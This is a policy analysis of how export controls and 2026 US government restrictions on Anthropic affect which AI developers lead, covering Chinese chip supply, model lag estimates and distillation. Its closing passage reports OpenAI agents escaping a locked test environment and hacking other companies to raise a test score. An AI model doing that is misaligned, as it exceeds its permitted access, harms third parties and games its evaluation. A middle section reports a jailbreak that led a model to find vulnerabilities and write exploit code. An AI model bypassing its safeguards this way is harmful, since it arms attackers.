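A government can weaken a leading company by cutting off its supplies, without removing anyone who works there. The United States did this to Huawei, a Chinese company that in early 2019 was the world's largest maker of telecom network equipment and second-largest seller of smartphones. That May, the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a license to sell to it. Google stopped providing its app store and services for new Huawei phones, which made the phones much harder to sell outside China.

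Huawei kept its position for another year. Chinese customers bought more of its phones, and in the second quarter of 2020 it briefly outsold both Samsung and Apple. It also still had advanced processors, which it designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. The United States then extended the controls to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped its deliveries in September 2020. Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021, and its total revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

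Part of that drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020. Under new owners Honor could buy chips again, and by 2022 it was one of the largest phone brands in China. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo took many of Huawei's other customers, and Apple gained at the expensive end of the Chinese market. All of them already had competitive phones and working supply chains, so buyers hardly had to wait.

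Huawei needed about three years to replace TSMC. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's process was comparable to one TSMC had introduced in 2018, which put Huawei's chips about five years behind. Rivals had taken Huawei's place in the phone market within a year of the cutoff.

Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thanks President Trump for the sanctions, which he says pushed the company toward self-reliance. Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, and its Ascend processors have become China's leading alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. But Ren has obvious reasons to describe the sanctions as a failure. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much AI computing power as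 Huawei. Huawei also owes much of its success in AI chips to a separate set of controls, which kept Nvidia from selling its best products in China.

### From buying chips to renting them

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government restricted those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that the controls had covered. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule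 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term expansion of the controls "albeit in fits and starts".

Chinese developers could also use chips they couldn't import by renting them in data centers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's own output was smaller. It had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to estimates that Cottier and Bye (2026) cite in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. At 0.76 of an H100 each, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s.

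A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts these rentals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing one customer's work among connected sites.

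Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Most of the rule's effects have therefore not yet occurred, and Chinese developers could still rent American chips while building their 2026 models.

Denying a company chips has different effects from barring it from training AI. If a Chinese court barred Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, from training AI, its researchers could take their skills to DeepSeek or Alibaba. When Moonshot runs short of chips, it keeps its researchers and can have them work on getting more out of the chips it has. It can also buy from Huawei, which then earns more money to improve its products. A shortage gives the company a strong motive to find a way around it, and more time to do so than a ban, which takes effect all at once.

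The chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent also remain available to other customers. In late November, Asian data centers were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rental price of Nvidia's advanced B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but cheaper rentals help whoever is still allowed to rent, so a control on followers could speed up the leaders a little.

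### Scarce chips and strong models

Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, because cooling limits how much power a data center can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were running. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

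Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data center. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

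Comparing single sites suggests how hard it would be to replace rented American chips with Huawei's, but it doesn't show how much compute a Chinese developer has, since the developer can combine several sites or rent abroad. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable supplies of this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

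Despite this, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the world in early December 2026, about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. This is a remarkable result for a company under export controls, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing the earlier Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information that KIberblick cites, so Moonshot's success mainly shows how much the earlier controls still allowed.

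DeepSeek has gone further with Chinese hardware, working with Huawei to adapt its models to Ascend chips. In December it said the newest of those chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. But serving customers is easier than training, because a small group of chips can answer one user's request, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

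Some may already be doing so on a large scale. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check that claim. Even if it is true, one can't tell from a model's size how close it is to the frontier. Analysts told the Associated Press in September that training in China still often relied on American chips (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

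The first reports about the November rule suggest that it could slow Chinese developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Kimi K4 would then not appear until the middle of 2027. These forecasts come from anonymous sources and concern a complete cutoff that hasn't happened, and a company that wants cheaper domestic chips or looser rules has an incentive to overstate the harm.

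If the forecast is right and each release brings the same advance as before, doubling the interval between releases would halve Moonshot's speed. A developer that starts three months behind the leader and moves at half the leader's speed is nine months behind after a year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors.

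### Why estimates of the lag differ

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so how far open-weight models trail closed ones gives a rough idea of how far China trails the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale to find when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

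Both figures are correct, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one is two months behind at release. Its lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. If it releases a model only once a year, still two months behind at release, the average rises to eight months and the maximum to fourteen. Other followers release models in between, so the gap for the whole group would be smaller.

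Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index and finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an independent evaluator. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. In Mozilla's fit, the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

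The lag also depends on the skill. Barry tracked hacking and related abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at them. Some of that gap may be deliberate. Moonshot limited its upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
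|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |

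Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet its model, Ergo, is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. That is hard to reconcile with the view that chips explain most of the lag. The lag also did not clearly grow as the controls tightened. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These are individual models with different aims, and Amazon may not have tried as hard as Moonshot to match the leaders. Still, a developer with fewer chips can evidently stay close to the leaders if it can learn from others.

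Benchmarks can make the followers look closer than they are in everyday use, because a test written before a new ability appeared doesn't measure the lead that ability creates. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on four tests that SemiAnalysis combined, almost level with the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 three months earlier, so DeepSeek had caught up with an older kind of model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a general pattern in which the best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models then catch up on those tasks at a much lower price.

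Unreleased models are another source of error, as Raschka acknowledges. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower waits only one month, the real lag is two months longer than the public one. This may partly explain why Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, 6 to 12 months, exceeds most public measurements. He can see Anthropic's unreleased models, but he is also a prominent supporter of chip controls and so not a neutral judge.

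After a removal, followers' lag behind the leaders' public models and their lag behind the leaders' internal models could both matter. If a court stopped a developer from releasing a finished model, followers would need to match only its last public model to take the lead in the market, but the public would wait longer for the unreleased model's abilities. The best public estimate is that the nearest Chinese follower is about three months behind the leaders' public models, and it is probably further behind their internal ones.

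### How followers learn from the leaders

Followers stay close partly because the leaders' work reaches them. Papers describe general methods, and open weights give other developers finished systems they can study, modify and use to generate training data. Researchers who change employers bring tacit knowledge with them, even across borders. Tencent, for example, hired a former OpenAI researcher, Yao Shunyu, as its chief AI scientist in 2025.

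Competitors can learn from a product even if its maker publishes nothing about how it works. Knowing that an approach works saves a developer from trying several others that don't. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024, 130 days before DeepSeek released R1, and kept most of its training method secret. But everyone could now see that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek then developed its own method and published it with R1's weights, so the rest of the field could learn from it.

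Distillation gives a follower much more detailed help, because a leading model's answers contain worked solutions that would otherwise require experts, or long and expensive computation, to produce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its models. An accusation by a competitor doesn't establish how much the answers helped, but companies are unlikely to go to such lengths for something useless.

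Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 is better evidence, because it came when access became harder. Z.ai planned to release the model, which has roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

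In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai made up for some of its lost access with its own research.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models as the three things that kept Chinese developers close to the frontier. According to Parekh, the American government and AI companies moved against all three in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which restriction matters most. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, any of the three could be the cause.

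### How fast followers would move without a leader

GLM-5.5 can be used to roughly estimate a follower's dependence on the leader. Suppose Z.ai normally needed six months for a major model, as Moonshot does, and losing distillation added one or two months. Z.ai would then work at 75% to 86% of its earlier speed. At that reduced speed, a follower that had kept pace three months behind the leader would need three and a half to four months, instead of three, to reach the point where the leader stopped. Two years after the leader's removal, the frontier would be six to nine months behind where it would have been had the leader stayed.

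This estimate is only slightly better than a guess. Other problems probably caused part of Z.ai's delay, which would make the estimate too high. But the safeguards didn't stop all distillation, and Z.ai could still see what the leaders' new products did. A follower that lost its leader entirely would lose that information too, so the real slowdown could be greater.

Mozilla's figures don't show how fast followers would progress once they had no leader to follow. In its fit, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so open models improved about 1.4 times as fast. But they were gaining capabilities that closed models already had. Once a follower catches up, it has to find out for itself which experiments fail.

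Losing one leading developer should slow followers much less than losing all of them. The leading American developers are only a few months apart, so a follower that had learned from Anthropic's models could turn to OpenAI's or Google's. Others would also keep publishing papers and open weights. The figures of 0.75 to 0.86 are therefore probably too pessimistic for the removal of a single developer.

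The next in line after an American leader would usually be another American developer, which would have its own research program and not be subject to export controls. It could take over the leader's staff, data centers and customers. The added customers might speed up its research, since Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers can pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A relative speed close to 1 therefore seems the most reasonable assumption for such a company.

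Chinese developers would set the frontier only if all the American ones stopped, and they could then lack both leading models to learn from and chips. If export controls on chips halved their speed and the loss of the leaders' help reduced it by another fifth, they would move at 0.4 times their old pace. They would need seven and a half months to close a three-month lag, and two and a half years for each later year of progress at the old pace. The combined effect might be worse than this estimate, because developers have used distillation to save computing power.

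There are also reasons to expect a faster pace. Sellers would look for other buyers for the chips that American developers no longer needed, and it would be hard to keep all of those chips from reaching Chinese developers. Huawei's output will grow in any case. China's government, given an unexpected chance to lead, could also pool the computing power that its developers now use separately. Moonshot's forecast of a year between releases assumes that the company has to work on its own.

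## The US government's restrictions on Anthropic in 2026

The Chinese developers that lost access to American chips were behind the leading developers. In 2026 the US government also twice restricted Anthropic, one of the leaders. In February and March it excluded Anthropic's Claude models from military work. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

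Anthropic could keep training models throughout, so neither measure removed it from frontier work. But both took away customers that rivals were ready to serve. The military dispute is also a direct test of whether a less restrictive supplier replaces a more restrictive one.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputed this history, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S.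 District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

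Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

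Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A formal designation followed in early March.

Congress created the supply chain label in 2010 to protect sensitive defense systems from sabotage by an adversary. A typical case would be a foreign manufacturer that hides a backdoor in its network equipment. The law lets the defense secretary use the label to keep a supplier's products out of those systems, but not to stop contractors from dealing with the supplier in their other business.

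Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law. Amazon and Google both sell to the military and provide Anthropic with computing power, so a boycott applied literally could have cut Anthropic off from the data centers it depends on. The boycott stood for four weeks and was the closest the US government had come to removing a leading developer. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the boycott, the presidential order and the designation, but left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose other suppliers.

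### Why two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the supply chain law.

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It backed away from this argument once it was clear that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model already running on military systems. It still feared that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgments into a future model before delivering it. Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so, and the government's conduct suggested its officials didn't believe it either. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries sent Amodei new contract language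 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, and the company had to challenge that designation in a different court. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department considered permitted and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

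The courts applied different laws, so the second ruling did not overturn the first. They also disagreed about how much evidence the government needs before it acts on distrust. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would sabotage its models and found none. The majority in Washington thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

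The appeals ruling makes it easier for the government to exclude a developer from defense work, because no buyer can fully inspect a large AI model for hidden tendencies. The government could therefore raise the same suspicion about any developer that has publicly disagreed with the department about how it should use AI.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon could continue to remove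 Claude from its systems in the meantime.

### Who took over the military work

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the Pentagon accepted conditions from OpenAI that were "functionally identical" to those it had just rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI says its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

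But Anthropic's terms prohibited its two excluded uses whether or not they were legal, while the contract language published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols.

However, OpenAI has more technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and can update. Anthropic had simply supplied its model to the department or a main contractor, and could not see what users asked the model to do.

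Suppose an analyst wants to combine commercially available location records on a million Americans, and the department's lawyers consider this legal. Doing so would probably have violated Anthropic's contract, but Anthropic would never have known. With OpenAI, the analyst could cite the contract's clause on lawful purposes, but OpenAI's software might detect the request and block it. OpenAI would then be refusing a use the department considers lawful, and the department had just excluded Anthropic for insisting on the right to do that.

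In a memo to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was hardly neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the department's business to OpenAI. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

Other suppliers followed. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. By May 1 the Pentagon had cleared eight companies for its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026): Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Curry's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (2026) explains that Amazon and Microsoft mainly contribute data centers,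 so not all eight companies replace Claude directly.

It is hard to tell whether any of them negotiated limits like OpenAI's. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails.

On paper, suppliers with fewer restrictions replaced one with more, partly because the buyer wanted that. A customer that drops a supplier for refusing a clause will look for one that accepts it. If a court had barred Anthropic over something unrelated, such as a patent, its customers would have had no special reason to prefer a less careful replacement. The case is therefore most relevant to situations where a developer is removed because of its caution.

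Such a removal can also make the remaining developers less careful. Any company negotiating with the Pentagon after February knew what could happen if it refused publicly. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. OpenAI still set red lines, which suggests that the pressure did not eliminate all limits, but it avoided a public fight over them.

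After excluding Anthropic, the government could find eight other suppliers for most purposes, but it still wanted an Anthropic model with abilities the others lacked. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking skills, available to selected partners for cyberdefense. News reports that month said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Amodei also met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model.

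### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Federal agencies obeyed the president's order quickly. The agency that manages the federal workforce blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

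Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its own agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1 percent of the $9 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had projected for the end of 2025. Anthropic stood to lose more if other companies dropped it to protect their own military contracts.

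The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since February. Lin answered that it had risen only because her injunction had restored normal business. She was right that four weeks of an uncertain boycott cannot show what a lasting one would do.

But her injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, which the appeals court refused to suspend in April, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic's valuation therefore rose while at least part of the exclusion was in force. In June, the company released a model that *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described as widely regarded as the most advanced in the world. Anthropic evidently stayed at the frontier despite losing most of its military business.

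### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for cyberdefense. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

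The order restricted access by nationality and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models for everyone. Checking location instead would have wrongly admitted a French engineer working in Chicago and wrongly blocked an American on vacation in Paris. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, the order was apparently the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips. If such orders become common, developers may need to collect proof of citizenship in advance. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls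 could obey a similar order without shutting down completely, so the next one might disrupt American customers much less.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later said the reason was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the code. If so, the order denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

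Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's concern had some basis. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic calls the strongest hacking abilities of any model. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of these abilities. But nobody had reported one for Fable 5, and barring foreign nationals would not have stopped an American from using one.

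The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5, which had been unavailable for 19 days, returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those instead.

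Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing. The suspension therefore gave the government more influence over a leading developer without replacing that developer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

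### Customers and capabilities

Customers who lost Fable 5 could return to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic, and they had only had three days to start relying on the new model. The suspension is therefore a weak test of what would happen if all of a leading developer's models became unavailable at once.

It nonetheless led some developers and businesses around the world to reassess their dependence on US technology, Shen reported. One day after the shutdown, Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the Z.ai models, launched GLM-5.2. Its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that his own model was fully open. Lizzi Lee, an expert on the Chinese economy at the Asia Society, thought the rise in Zhipu's share price showed that investors had immediately seen the opportunity.

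A rising share price doesn't show that customers had moved, and investors were also reacting to a new flagship model that Zhipu must have built before the order. Developers had been adopting Chinese open-weight models since well before June, so any growth over the summer partly continued that trend. A better test would compare how often the same customers used each model before June 12, during the suspension and after July 1. If most of them returned in July, the order only interrupted their use of Fable 5. The interruption did Anthropic lasting harm if their use of Chinese models stayed above the earlier trend.

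The most likely lasting effect is that customers now prepare for a shutdown. Fortune (2026) argued that the order had forced potential customers of American models to recognize that they need fallback options. A software company can set up its product to send requests to a second model when the first is unavailable. The company might not use the second model in normal times, so usage figures would not change, but it could switch within minutes if necessary. Darknet sellers with accounts on several markets had a similar advantage when the police closed one.

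Customers had good reason to prepare, because they didn't know the suspension would be short. About two weeks into it, the forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* cited a prediction market that gave American customers only about a 30 percent chance of having the model back by July 1.

The order had much less effect on the frontier. Anthropic still had both models and could keep training new ones. A rival with an equally good model could have taken the lead in the market, but none appeared in those 19 days. Shen noted that American models kept a significant technological lead over Chinese ones. The suspension may have slowed followers a little, since nobody could train on Fable 5's answers while it was offline.

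The restrictions could also have slowed Anthropic's research. The forum post cites estimates that 30 to 70 percent of the company's employees are foreign nationals, who could not legally use its best models. If half of the researchers lost access, and the new models made a researcher 20 percent faster than the older ones did, average speed would fall from 1.2 to 1.1 times what it was with the older models, a loss of about 8 percent. That would be about a day and a half of work over 19 days, or a month over a year.

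The post also argues that a lead matters for safety. A careful developer that is ahead can slow down when one of its models worries it, but if a government order has already used up the lead, slowing down means falling behind.

### Whether other developers held back

In June, other developers had reason to think the government might restrict them next, since users can bypass every developer's safeguards in some way. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. *The Once and Future Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that no American company would release a model as strong as Mythos without first asking the government's permission.

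At least one company, OpenAI, did hold back. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, The Jerusalem Post reported. Altman didn't object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The releases that followed show the delay was short.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
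| June 2 | Trump signs an order creating voluntary government vetting of new models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6, Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1 and Thinking Machines releases Inkling |
| By early September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 |
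| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-5.6 probably reached the public a few weeks late, but within about two months both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models. If the June 12 order made American companies more hesitant, by September that hesitation had largely disappeared or had shrunk to a routine consultation too short to show in the release dates.

OpenAI might have waited even without the action against Anthropic. The vetting order of June 2 already allowed the government, with a developer's agreement, to examine its most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A delay of a few weeks fits that procedure. But after June 12, a developer that declined a voluntary review knew the government might respond with a compulsory order, so the two measures probably reinforced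 each other.

Delaying a model's release also slows its developer much less than delaying its training. OpenAI had already built GPT-5.6, and its researchers could presumably use it while the public waited. If vetting delayed the release of every new American model by a month, new models would still come out at the same pace.

How much the June order deterred other developers also depends on why they thought it was issued. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, a post by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Ball could not at first tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". If the administration was punishing Anthropic for the earlier dispute, other developers could protect themselves by staying on good terms with the administration. If hacking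 was the concern, they would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and still had to delay GPT-5.6, which suggests that security concerns were at least part of the reason. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its full launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order three days after launch.

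## Leading developers that slow down by choice

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked it to. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training on their own initiative. Anthropic announced its delay only on November 30, so it is too early to see whether the lead has moved. But economists have modeled how long a leader can wait before a follower passes it, and when waiting benefits the leader. An experiment has also tested how people behave when they fall behind in a race.

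### From a petition to a delayed training run

Calls to slow AI development grew after an accident at OpenAI. In July, the company's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. OpenAI itself had helped with the wording, according to Altman.

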